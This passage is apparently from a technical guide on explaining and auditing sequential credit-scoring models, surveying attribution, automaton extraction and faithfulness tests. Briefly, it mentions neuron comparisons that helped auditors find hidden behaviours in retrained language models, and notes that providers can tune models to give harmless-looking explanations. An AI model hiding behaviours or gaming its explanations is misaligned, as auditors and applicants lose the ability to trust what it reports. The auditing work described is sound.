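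One test of FIT used hospital monitoring data. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, removing the 50 observations that FIT ranked highest for each patient lowered the AUC by 0.133, compared with 0.095 for the 50 that occlusion ranked highest. FIT did worse than occlusion and several other methods on a model that predicts treatments such as ventilation.

### Learning which inputs to keep

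*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces Dynamask, a method that searches for the smallest part of the input that is enough to reproduce the prediction. Dynamask gives each number x in the sequence a mask value m between 0 and 1 and replaces x with m × x + (1 − m) × μ, where μ can be the average of x and its neighbours in time. It then adjusts the mask values to bring the prediction as close as possible to the original while keeping only a chosen fraction of the inputs. Repeating this with different fractions shows how few inputs are enough.

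Dynamask adjusts the mask with gradients, so a bank that sees only the supplier's scores can't use it in this form. But its explanations can be much more selective than those of other methods. In a test on artificial data where exactly a third of the inputs mattered, Dynamask marked 32 percent of the inputs as important, while integrated gradients marked 87 percent.

Replacing inputs with averages of their neighbours has a serious weakness when explaining credit decisions. If a customer has missed every payment, the average of the neighbouring months is also a missed payment, so the mask changes nothing. Dynamask would then rate no month as important, although the missed payments are the whole reason for the refusal. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) presents a method that learns the replacement values as well as the mask, instead of using a fixed average.

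### Altered sequences that could never occur

Like integrated gradients, many of these methods run the model on inputs that no customer could produce. TimeSHAP's average event, for example, is partly a login and partly a transaction. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of impossible inputs from electricity forecasting, such as a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon.

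SHAPformer is a transformer that can run with inputs missing. During training, each group of inputs has a 50 percent chance of being hidden, so the model learns to make predictions without it. To hide a group after training, the software sets the group's attention weights to zero, so that no information from the group reaches the prediction. The method therefore needs no baseline or invented values. With 13 groups of inputs, the software can run every combination and calculate an exact Shapley value for each group.

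On real electricity data, SHAPformer explained a forecast in 0.6 seconds, while a standard Shapley method applied to an ordinary transformer took 484 seconds. SHAPformer's forecasts were only about 1 percent less accurate, but it took longer to train. The main obstacle for a lender is that the model has to learn during training to handle missing inputs, so a bank can't add this ability to a supplier's model by querying it. Nobody has yet shown that SHAPformer works as well on credit records.

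More realistic alterations don't guarantee a better explanation. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) rearranges blocks of a series and varies the strength of its cycles, which preserves its general shape. It then fits a simple local model, much as LIME does. It beat TimeSHAP on two datasets and lost on two in a test of whether the inputs it ranked highest affected the forecasts. Li and colleagues attribute its weaker results to the simple model, which can't follow strongly nonlinear behaviour.

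For payment records, a lender can begin with rules that exclude impossible histories, such as a settlement before the customer has any debt. It should also ask someone who knows the data to look at a sample of the altered records.

### Sampling error and the number of queries

When software samples the combinations at random, two explanations of the same decision may differ. In the two-input example, a single random order gives the missing settlement a value of either 0.504 or −0.696. The average of ten random orders would have a standard error of about 0.19, twice the size of the true value, −0.096, so even the sign of the average would be uncertain.

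The error can be large in practice. Bento and colleagues ran TimeSHAP ten times on the same full histories and found that the standard deviation of a contribution was 1.71 times its average. Grouping old events with a tolerance of 0.025 reduced this to 0.98. That is still high, although contributions close to zero probably account for much of it. They used up to 32,000 combinations per explanation. A lender should repeat the calculation for each refusal and check whether the main reasons stay the same. If they don't, the lender needs to use more combinations or switch to fewer, broader factors.

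Broader factors can also greatly reduce the number of queries. Hertel and colleagues calculate that the standard method would need 4,368,000 queries to explain one electricity forecast with 2,184 inputs treated separately, but only 26,000 with the inputs in 13 groups. A bank that pays its supplier for each score should agree in advance on a price for the extra queries that explanations require. With each explanation, it should record the baseline, the number of queries, the variation between runs and the model version, so that a reviewer can repeat the calculation.

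## Describing the whole model for an auditor

Tracing a score back through the network, or altering one applicant's record, explains one decision. An auditor has broader questions, such as whether a missed payment ever stops counting, whether the model keeps track of something it shouldn't, like nationality, and whether it would approve any record that no sensible lender would. Thousands of individual explanations might suggest answers, but only for the records that someone thought to explain.

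The example account has only 16 possible four-month payment records without a debt settlement. Checking them all shows that the lender approves anyone who missed at most one payment and anyone who paid in both of the last two months. This description is complete, and an auditor can use it. But nobody can list every record that an LSTM might read over several years, so an auditor of a real model has to get a description some other way.

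### Reading single units

One approach is to look for units of the hidden state that track something a person would recognize. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They coloured the text by the value of one memory cell at a time. One cell started each line at a high value and fell steadily until the line ended, so it worked as a line-length counter. Another switched on inside quotation marks, and others tracked comments or indentation depth. The quotation cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although training had passed the error signal back over only 100.

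These are selected examples from networks with hundreds of cells. They show that readable cells exist, but not how common they are.

Karpathy and colleagues also found several cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and described these cells as nearly perfect integrators. An auditor checking whether a model forgets should look at the exact gate values, because a gate that stays at 0.999 leaves 90 percent of the cell's content after 100 steps, while one that stays at 0.9 leaves less than 0.003 percent.

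The best-known readable unit comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without telling it which reviews were favourable. A simple classifier using just one of the units sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 92.9 percent for a classifier using all 4,096. When they held that unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote new reviews, most of the reviews had the matching sentiment, which is good evidence that the network uses the unit.

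Radford and colleagues labeled one unit in 4,096, or 0.02 percent, but they didn't try to label the rest, so this figure doesn't estimate the share of units that are readable. An auditor could copy their approach by training a classifier to predict nationality from a credit model's hidden state. If the classifier relies mostly on one unit, the auditor could change that unit's value to see whether decisions depend on it. If no unit stands out, the information may still be spread over many units.

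The step and sine-wave tests of Hasani and colleagues don't require anyone to guess what a unit means. In the step test, the researchers take one cell out of a trained LSTM, raise its input from 0 to 1, and measure how far its output moves and how long it takes to settle. In the example account, an unbroken run of on-time payments moves the score towards 5, and it gets 90 percent of the way in 11 months. With a settlement on record every month, the score moves towards only 1.25 and gets 90 percent of the way in two months. The result therefore depends on the cell's other inputs, and a cell tested alone lacks the other cells that normally help set its gates.

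Hasani and colleagues checked their predictions by removing cells one at a time from networks with 128 cells. In the networks that forecast carbon dioxide levels and recognized handwritten digits, removing the cells with the strongest responses hurt performance the most. In a network that predicted protein structure, the average error stayed about the same whichever cells they removed. An auditor would probably learn little about a network like that by examining its cells one by one.

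### The new argument about neurons in language models

The question of how many units are readable came up again in late 2026, this time about language models. Many researchers had given up on individual neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and had trained additional networks to extract cleaner features. But in January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse a basis as those learned features, so an explanation in terms of neurons needn't be longer.

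In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further, arguing that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative values are counted separately. A companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in use in each layer of one model raised its prediction error by just 2.9 percent.

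Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

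*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be right, since a person could label most neurons correctly without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

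The amount an auditor would have to read is also a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token (a word or part of one), though a smaller share of their total. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number grows about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted away from trying to understand models completely and towards safety work that can produce benefits sooner.

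An auditor may not need a complete account. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A bank that adapts an open language model could make the same comparison. But all this evidence comes from transformers trained mainly on text, so it doesn't show how many cells are readable in an LSTM trained on payments.

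### Replacing the network with a finite automaton

A finite automaton is much simpler than a recurrent network. It has a fixed number of states, a table that gives the next state for each current state and input, and a list of the states that mean "approve". If it has only a few states, an auditor can draw it on one page and follow any record through it.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, to extract an automaton from a network. L* needs answers to two types of query. A membership query is whether the network accepts a particular sequence, and the software answers it by running the network on that sequence. An equivalence query is whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every sequence. If it doesn't, the answer must include a counterexample,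 which is a sequence on which they differ.

Nobody can test every sequence, so Weiss and colleagues compare the automaton with a rough map of the network's hidden states, which they call an abstraction:

1. Treat all possible hidden states as one region.
2. Start from the network's initial hidden state and try each possible input. Record which region the network reaches and which state the automaton reaches. Continue from each new region, using the first hidden state found there to represent the whole region.
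3. If the network and the automaton decide differently on a sequence, return it to L* as a counterexample. L* then proposes a larger automaton.
4. If one region matches two different automaton states, find an ending that should lead to different decisions from those two states, and run the network on it. If the network contradicts the automaton, return the counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, so split it and start again from step 2.
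5. Stop when each region matches only one automaton state.

The example account shows how this works and how it can fail. Let P be an on-time payment and M a missed one, with no settlements. L* starts with five membership queries.

| Record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | Refuse |
| P | 1 | Approve |
| M | −1 | Refuse |
| PP | 1.8 | Approve |
| PM | −0.2 | Refuse |

These answers fit a two-state automaton that starts in "refuse", moves to "approve" after every P, and moves to "refuse" after every M.

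For the equivalence query, the software first puts all scores in one region. The empty record and the record P are both in that region but match different automaton states. The network refuses the first and approves the second, as the automaton does, so the software keeps the automaton and splits the region halfway between their scores, at 0.5. It then tries again, and every score it reaches below 0.5 matches "refuse" and every score above matches "approve". The software stops, and the auditor reads that the lender approves anyone who paid last month.

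This is wrong, because the applicant in the example account paid last month and was refused. The automaton is wrong about 4 of the 16 four-month records. The software used 0, the first score it found below 0.5, to represent all scores below 0.5. A payment raises a score of 0 to 1, which is enough for approval, but it raises a score of −1 only to 0.2, which is not.

If the lender's rule kept 0.2 of the past score every month instead of 0.8, the software would follow the same steps and return the same automaton. The automaton would then be correct for records of any length, because one on-time payment would always bring the score to at least 0.75 and one missed payment would bring it to −0.75 or lower.

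Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the abstraction doesn't guarantee agreement with the network. One of their LSTM experiments stopped too early, at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. To reduce this risk, they make the first split much finer by dividing up to about ten of the hidden state's numbers. That can't help here because the example account has only one number. Testing known cases is a better safeguard. If the auditor had included the refused applicant's record as a test, the software would have found the mistake immediately.

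The method works well when the network has learned a simple pattern. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on patterns that a ten-state automaton can describe, and the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8 percent of test sequences. Each extraction took at most 30 seconds. An older method, which divides the range of every hidden number into equal intervals, hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds, and by then its automata often had over 60,000 states.

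The method can also find a network's mistakes when it fails to produce a useful automaton. An LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no such mistake in 400 seconds. The best automaton for this network had 134 states and was nearly as inaccurate as guessing, but an auditor could still have used the counterexamples. For a credit model, they would be a short list of absurd records that the model approves.

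### Stating the rule in temporal logic

An automaton describes how to reach a decision step by step, so the reader still has to work out the general rule. *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (Ghosh and Neider, 2020) instead describes the network in linear temporal logic, which adds a few terms about time to ordinary logic, including F ("at some point"), G ("always") and X ("at the next step"). For example, if M stands for a missed payment and P for an on-time one, F M means that the customer missed at least one payment, and G(M → X P) means that an on-time payment immediately follows every missed one.

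The auditor can also use a formula to limit the question to certain records, which often makes the answer shorter. Among four-month records with at least two missed payments, the lender in the example account approves only those in which the last two payments were on time.

Ghosh and Neider's program, LEXR, repeatedly proposes a small formula that fits the sequences it has tried so far. It then tests the formula on new random sequences and uses any mistakes to improve the next proposal. The number of tests for proposal i is

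(1/ε) × (i × ln 2 − ln δ)

where ε is the error rate the auditor will tolerate and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. If both are 0.05, the first proposal needs 74 tests and the fifth needs 130. When a formula passes all its tests, the auditor can be at least 95 percent confident that it is wrong for less than 5 percent of sequences.

The 5 percent applies to sequences drawn in the same way as the tests. If the auditor samples ordinary applicants, all the errors could affect one small group, such as people with debt settlements. Running LEXR separately for each group that matters would be safer. Some rules cannot be written as formulas in this language, including one that depends on whether the number of missed payments is even. Ghosh and Neider report that their formulas were often small and typically more accurate than automata extracted by another method that relies on random tests.

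### Approximating the model with recent histories

Automata and temporal logic need a limited list of inputs and a yes-or-no decision. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (Tunyi, 2026) presents KARMA, a method for models that forecast measurements. KARMA approximates the model with a Markov chain of order K, in which the probabilities of the next value depend only on the last K steps.

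To choose K, KARMA replaces everything before the last K steps with a fixed filler and measures the average change in the forecast over many input windows. It selects the smallest K for which some filler keeps the average change below a chosen tolerance. It then sorts each measurement into two to five ranges, such as low, medium and high, and estimates how often each recent history leads the model to forecast each range. It uses these estimates to rank the variables, show how many steps back each one matters, pick out histories that lead to unusual forecasts, and flag histories with too little data.

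Tunyi's main example is a convolutional network that reads the last 24 values of 11 pollution and weather variables in Beijing. The last four values of each variable were enough to keep the average change within the tolerance (0.046 against 0.049). Dew point had the most influence on the forecasts.

In four of five tests on artificial data with known links between variables, KARMA found every real link. In the remaining test, which was the largest with eight variables, it found 71 percent of them. In one test, 30 percent of the links it reported were false. On real data, Tunyi removed the quarter of time steps that each method ranked highest and measured how much the forecasts changed. KARMA came first or tied for first on all three models of electrical transformer temperature. On the Beijing data, it tied for first on one model and trailed on the other two.

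The paper describes a model as "provably insensitive" to anything older than the last K steps, and assigns those older inputs a certified importance of zero. This is too strong, because the test limits only the average change. In the example account, suppose again that 90 percent of applicants pay on time in any given month. Replacing month 1 with an on-time payment changes nothing for applicants who already paid on time and raises the score by 1.024 for the rest, an average change of about 0.102. With a tolerance of 0.11, KARMA would certify that month 1 doesn't matter. But an applicant who missed months 1 and 3 has a score of 0.328, and paying in month 1 would have raised it to 1.352, enough for approval. An auditor should therefore also ask for the largest score change found in the test and the number of decisions that flipped.

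The guarantee for individual links is weak too. Under the paper's condition, the proof shows only that the chance of reporting a link that doesn't exist is below 1/2 and the chance of missing a strong link is below 1. KARMA did much better than this in the tests, so the tests are better evidence for its links than the proof.

### Matching the method to the audit question

Scale limits each method differently. People can inspect single units in a network of any size, but a larger network gives them more units to inspect. Complicated behaviour is a problem for the automaton method, but a large hidden state isn't necessarily one, since the method handled networks with 500 hidden numbers per layer. For KARMA, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of variables and steps. With three ranges per variable, 11 variables and four steps, there are about 10^21. KARMA avoids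 most of these by using only histories that occur in the data, so it can't describe how the model would treat an unfamiliar one.

A bank could make any of these methods more practical by auditing a model that takes a few monthly categories as input instead of thousands of raw transactions. Grouping transactions only for the audit is riskier, because the model may treat two transactions in the same category differently.

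| Audit question | Single units | Automaton or temporal logic | KARMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model ever forget an old event? | Forget gates show how quickly each cell loses its content, but not whether the loss affects decisions | Yes, if records that differ only in the old event eventually lead to the same decisions; depends on an accurate automaton or formula | Gives the average effect of older inputs; can miss rare cases |
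| Does it track nationality? | Can reveal a unit that does; can't rule it out | Only if nationality is one of the inputs | Shows the influence of nationality if it is an input, but not whether the model infers it |
| Does it approve absurd records? | Doesn't search for them | Counterexamples can reveal them | Covers only histories found in the data |
| What makes it impractical? | Too many units to read | Many possible inputs or complicated behaviour | Many variables combined with a long memory |

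## Testing whether the explanation is faithful to the model

An attribution can look convincing and still misdescribe the model. When the example account had a debt settlement in month 3, three methods gave the settlement 0.096, 0.048 and 0, and a letter based on any of them would have sounded equally plausible. A lender should therefore test an explanation method on its own model before sending anyone the results. The five steps, roughly in order of increasing effort, are to check that the contributions add up, randomize the model's weights, delete inputs in order of importance, compare several methods, and try a task with a known answer.

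### Checking the total and randomizing the weights

If the contributions don't add up to the correct total, the cause may be a programming mistake or too few steps. A correct total proves very little because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, a method designed to produce one passes this check automatically. In the example account, giving each of the four months 0.018 would also produce the right total, 0.072, without explaining anything.

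For the second check, the lender replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and explains the same applications again. An explanation that hardly changes can't be describing what the model learned. Julius Adebayo and co-authors introduced this check in 2018. *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022) cites their finding that some methods appealed to experts although the results didn't depend on the model. It is easy to trust such an explanation of payment records by mistake. A program that highlighted every missed payment would correctly pick out months 2 and 3 of the example account, but it would do the same for any other model.

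The lender should compare the sizes of the contributions as well as their order. If the rule in the example account kept 0.3 of the past score instead of 0.8, the contributions would change from 0.512, −0.64, −0.8 and 1 to 0.027, −0.09, −0.3 and 1. Their order by size would stay the same, although the missed payments would count for much less.

### Deleting inputs in order of importance

The deletion test removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, one after another, and records the model's score after each removal. It assumes that removing an important input changes the score a lot and removing an unimportant one hardly changes it.

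In the example account, the explanation ranks the missed payment in month 3 as the most harmful and the one in month 2 as second. Deleting month 3, by setting its payment term to zero, raises the score from 0.072 to 0.872, and deleting month 2 as well raises it to 1.512. Deleting months at random would leave the score at an average of 0.054 after one deletion and 0.036 after two, so the explanation does far better than chance. The test also detects the smaller mistake of ranking month 2 above month 3, which came from reading the score after each payment. Deleting month 2 first raises the score only to 0.712. Both orders reach 1.512 after the second deletion, so the lender has to compare the scores after each deletion.

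The lender can also keep only the inputs the explanation ranks highest. With only months 2 and 3 left, the score is −1.44 and the lender still refuses, so those two payments are enough to produce the refusal.

Deleting several inputs at once can be misleading when some of them helped the applicant and others hurt. In the example account, the two largest contributions by size are 1 for month 4 and −0.8 for month 3. Deleting both changes the score by only 0.2, because their effects nearly cancel out. A worse ranking, with months 4 and 1 at the top, would change the score by 1.512 and look much better. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) suggests deleting inputs one at a time and adding up the size of each change, which gives 1.8 for the correct ranking and 1.512 for the worse one.

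The new measure reversed the ranking of Extrmask and integrated gradients on a recurrent network that predicts deaths in hospital. When Jang and colleagues deleted the fifth of the inputs that each method ranked highest, all at once, the predicted probability fell by 0.23 for Extrmask, which learns both a mask and the replacement values, and by about 0.001 for integrated gradients. When they deleted 50 inputs one at a time, integrated gradients scored 0.342 and Extrmask 0.204. FIT and Dynamask, both designed for time series, scored 0.015 and 0.052.

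These figures give only a provisional ranking. A method can raise its score by alternating between helpful and harmful inputs, and the researchers introduced the measure together with their own method, which ranked first. Scores also depend heavily on the replacement values. Integrated gradients scored only 0.172 when the researchers replaced deleted inputs with averages instead of zeros.

They also recommend measuring the change in the model's prediction rather than the loss of accuracy, which many studies use. If a model relies on an irrelevant input, deleting that input can make the model more accurate, so a faithful explanation would fail a test based on accuracy loss.

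### Deleted inputs that the model has never seen

Deletion has the same weakness as the explanation methods that alter records, because a payment term of 0 never occurs in the example lender's data. An LSTM's score could change because the record is strange, even if the deleted payment hardly mattered.

Sara Hooker and co-authors proposed deleting the same inputs from the training data and retraining the model, so that it learns from data with the same gaps. Turbé and colleagues object that the retrained model may work differently from the original. If a customer's income and spending carry much the same information, a model retrained without income can use spending instead and predict just as well. Income would then seem unimportant in the test, although the original model may have relied on it heavily.

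One solution is to corrupt random parts of the inputs when first training the model, and again in the same way during the test. The lender can then test the model it actually uses. But it has to plan this before training, and can't do it with a model that a supplier has already trained.

In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, researchers at Capital One trained a second model with the same design as the original, giving each event a 5 percent chance of being blank during training. They computed attributions from the unchanged original model and used the second to measure the effect of removing events. This avoids retraining for every explanation method. However, the second model doesn't make the decisions, so a lender would first have to check that both models respond to applicants in much the same way.

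An easier precaution is to delete inputs in two ways and check whether the conclusion holds. *GRAIL* (2026) does this by replacing them once with a neutral filler, which needn't look realistic, and once with newly generated, realistic values. For the example account, the lender could replace the missed payments with on-time ones, which real customers make. The score would rise to 1.672 after replacing month 3 and to 2.952 after also replacing month 2, so month 3 would again have the larger effect.

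Averages can hide failures in all these versions. The Capital One benchmark averages the effect of deletions over all test sequences before it compares effect with importance, so a method could score well and still be wrong about many individual people. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) examines how much results vary around a method's average. A lender should do the same and read the worst cases, since each applicant gets only one explanation. It should also look at refusals and approvals separately, because test results can differ between the classes a model predicts and only refused applicants will receive a letter. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) investigates the causes of these differences.

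### When methods disagree

If two methods give different reasons for the same refusal, at least one of them may be wrong. Such disagreements are common, and in interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent of participants reported encountering them in their daily work. Turbé and colleagues applied four methods to one transformer's diagnosis of a patient from a heart recording, and the methods highlighted very different parts of the signal.

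Some disagreements disappear once the methods use the same baseline and explain the same output, so a lender should match both before comparing methods. If the methods still disagree about a main reason, the lender can change the corresponding input and run the model again.

Agreement between explanation methods is limited evidence that they are faithful to the model. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and relevance propagation give identical results for any account without a settlement. A lender that compared them only on such accounts would not notice that one of them ignores settlements, so the comparison needs to include unusual records.

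### Two experiments with known answers

Nobody knows the correct attribution for an LSTM trained on a real task, but researchers can train one on a task where they do know it. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers placed at random positions in a sequence of distracting numbers. The distracting numbers came in through a separate input, so the network could tell them apart from the two that mattered. For each task, the researchers trained 50 LSTMs with one memory cell each and tested them on 2,500 new sequences. In a correct explanation, the attributions should closely track the values of the two numbers and be zero for the distracting ones.

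They also tested the methods on an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They took 1,849 sentences of at least ten words and deleted up to three words from each. The last column of the table gives the results of deleting the most relevant words first from sentences that the LSTM had classified correctly. On its scale, 0 is the loss of accuracy from deleting random words, and 100 is the loss from deleting the words whose occlusion changed the predicted probability most.

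| Method | Addition: correlation with each number (correct: 1 and 1) | Subtraction: correlation with each number (correct: 1 and −1) | Deleting words from reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.98 and −0.99 | 66 |
| Occlusion, measured on the score | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.99 and −0.69 | 96 |
| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.99 and −0.99 | 97 |
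| Relevance propagation, equal split | 0.29 and 0.51 | 0.08 and −0.29 | −3 |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 and 1.00 | −0.26 and −0.50 | 92 |

Subtraction, unlike addition, depends on which number comes first, so the LSTM has to use its gates to keep track of the order. On subtraction, occlusion gave only 25 percent of the total relevance to the two numbers that mattered. Arras and colleagues think this happened because the network had always seen two numbers in training and didn't work reliably when one was missing. Many people regard occlusion as the most direct explanation method available, but it has the same problem as the deletion test. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition did poorly because the gate values were often close to 0 or 1, where the method's approximation is poor.

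Relevance propagation that gives all credit to the signal is the only method in the table that did well throughout. This is good evidence for using it on a standard LSTM, but neither task tests its known weakness with events that act only through a gate, such as a debt settlement. The researchers also left out integrated gradients because earlier studies had found it inferior, but it beat nearly every other method in the tests by Jang and colleagues.

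The results also show why one test isn't enough. Contextual decomposition failed at subtraction but did nearly as well as the best methods on reviews. Deleting a few strong words like "terrible" is probably a weak test of how well a method handles order, which matters a lot in a payment history.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested more explanation methods on more data. They generated 70 artificial datasets, most made up of random series with 50 variables and 50 time steps. In a known block of each series, they raised the values for one class and lowered them for the other. They trained LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers to tell the classes apart, and reported results for networks over 95 percent accurate. When they deleted values to test the explanations, they replaced them with fresh draws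 from the process that generated the data, so the deletions didn't create strange inputs.

Most methods found the right time steps but highlighted almost every variable at those steps, including ones that contained only noise. A lender could therefore identify the month that mattered but not the reason, as with coarse attention weights. LSTMs were the hardest to explain. Deleting the inputs that a method ranked highest didn't clearly do more damage than deleting inputs at random.

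Ismail and colleagues suggest handling time and variables separately. Their method blanks out each time step in turn and measures how much the attribution changes. For the time steps that matter, it then does the same with each variable and multiplies the two results. With plain gradients on a convolutional network, this raised a combined measure of precision and completeness, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. These scores are still low. The method also needs up to 2,550 extra attributions for a record with 50 variables and 50 time steps.

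Their experiment also casts doubt on the deletion test, because the methods whose deletions reduced accuracy fastest were often the worst at finding the planted block.

### What later benchmarks changed

Turbé and colleagues make two criticisms of this experiment. A network can solve the task by detecting that some values are higher on average, without learning anything about order. It also needn't use the whole planted block, so an explanation that highlights only part of the block may be faithful. They built new artificial data in which the network has to combine at least two variables and learn how values change over time.

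The second criticism applies to any planted answer. On one artificial dataset used by Jang and colleagues, Extrmask found more of the planted inputs than integrated gradients did, and with greater precision, but integrated gradients did better when the researchers deleted inputs one at a time. Integrated gradients may be better at finding the inputs the network used, even if Extrmask is better at finding those the designers planted.

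Deletion tests on real data always involve some judgment because they require choosing replacement values. Tests with known answers remain useful because they avoid this choice, and *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) adds one for this reason. *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a Python package for evaluating attribution methods on artificial series with known answers.

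A lender could also build a test that resembles its own decisions. It could train an LSTM to imitate the rule in the example account, with settlements in some of the records, and confirm that the LSTM reproduces the rule's scores. The formula gives the true effect of every change, so a method that attributes no effect to the settlements would fail the test. The lender would learn this before writing to anyone whose settlement had affected the decision.

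### What a reader can conclude from a faithful explanation

All five tests require access to the model, but an applicant has only the letter. Even a faithful letter may let the applicant conclude very little. For example, a letter that only repeated the score would be faithful but useless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 30 November 2026) defines what an explanation must add to be informative.

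Their definition starts with F, the set of all models that the reader considers possible. The prediction for the applicant's record rules out every model that would have given a different prediction, which leaves a set called F_predict. The explanation also rules out models that would have received a different explanation, which leaves F_explain. The explanation is informative for samples of n records if

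Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

Here S is a random sample of n records, F_predict|S is the set of all combinations of predictions that the models in F_predict can give for those records, and F_explain|S is defined the same way for F_explain. The symbol ⊊ means that the first set is a proper subset of the second. There must therefore be some chance of drawing records for which the explanation rules out a combination of predictions that was possible before.

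One of their theorems concerns gradients. It assumes that the inputs lie within fixed limits and that every region within those limits has some chance of occurring. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient is uninformative in this sense, even if the gradient can't exceed a known size. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how quickly it can change between nearby records. The proof bends a function in a tiny region around the applicant's record, which can give it any gradient there without affecting its predictions for the sampled records. A limit on how fast the gradient changes prevents this.

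Suppose the lender in the example account reports that month 3 has a gradient of 0.8. An applicant can work out from this that paying in month 3 would have raised the score by 1.6, but only if they know that the lender adds up weighted payments. Without knowing the rule, they can't rule out that the gradient falls to zero just beyond the current record.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth has a known limit. A counterfactual is informative even for complicated models if it is the closest record with a different decision, because every closer record must get the same decision as the applicant. The search programs that lenders use don't normally guarantee that they find the closest record. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting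 more doesn't help in those cases.

The theory covers only tabular data, where each record has the same fixed columns, and leaves text and language models for later work. It would cover a table of twelve monthly balances but not a transaction history of varying length with written descriptions. The gradient theorem also doesn't apply to payment terms that are always +1 or −1, because it requires inputs that can take any value in between.

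The standard is also strict, since it counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty. A trained LSTM is unlikely to be as erratic as the worst function in the proof, and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for finding bugs and exploring data. Their results still strengthen Rudin's case for simple models in high-stakes decisions. A lender that keeps a complicated model can test how far an explanation holds and tell the applicant the result, for example that the main reason would be the same if the applicant's income were 10 percent higher or lower. A provider can also tune a model or an explanation method to give harmless-looking explanations, so someone independent should repeat the tests.

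### Direct influence and influence passed on over time

Customers who miss one payment often miss the next, perhaps because of a late fee. If a model uses only month 3, month 2 will still help to predict its score, because payments in the two months are related. An explanation that attributed the score to month 2 would reflect a real pattern in the customer's finances but misstate which month the model used.

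*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) argues that this confusion is common when a method gives each input a separate score. It tests forecasting models that take two consecutive values as input, the second of which depends on the first. The first model uses only the later value, so the earlier one should get a score of zero. Another uses both. In the last model, both values appear in the formula, but the earlier one cancels out for all data that can occur, so the paper again counts zero as correct.

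| Method | Later value only (correct: 0) | Both values (correct: above 0) | Earlier value cancels out (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These results support only part of the argument. According to the paper, Shapley values credit the earlier value even when the model uses only the later one, but KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP gave the earlier value zero credit. The claim does hold for Shapley values that fill in hidden inputs from matching records, which can credit an input the model never uses. FIT instead misses a real influence.

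The last column is open to dispute. The earlier value is in the formula, and if a bank recorded it wrongly, the usual relationship between the two values would no longer hold and the forecast would change. A customer with a wrong entry would want the explanation to mention that entry. The evidence also comes from tiny models and from explanations of a model's overall behaviour, so it doesn't show how often the problem affects individual credit decisions.

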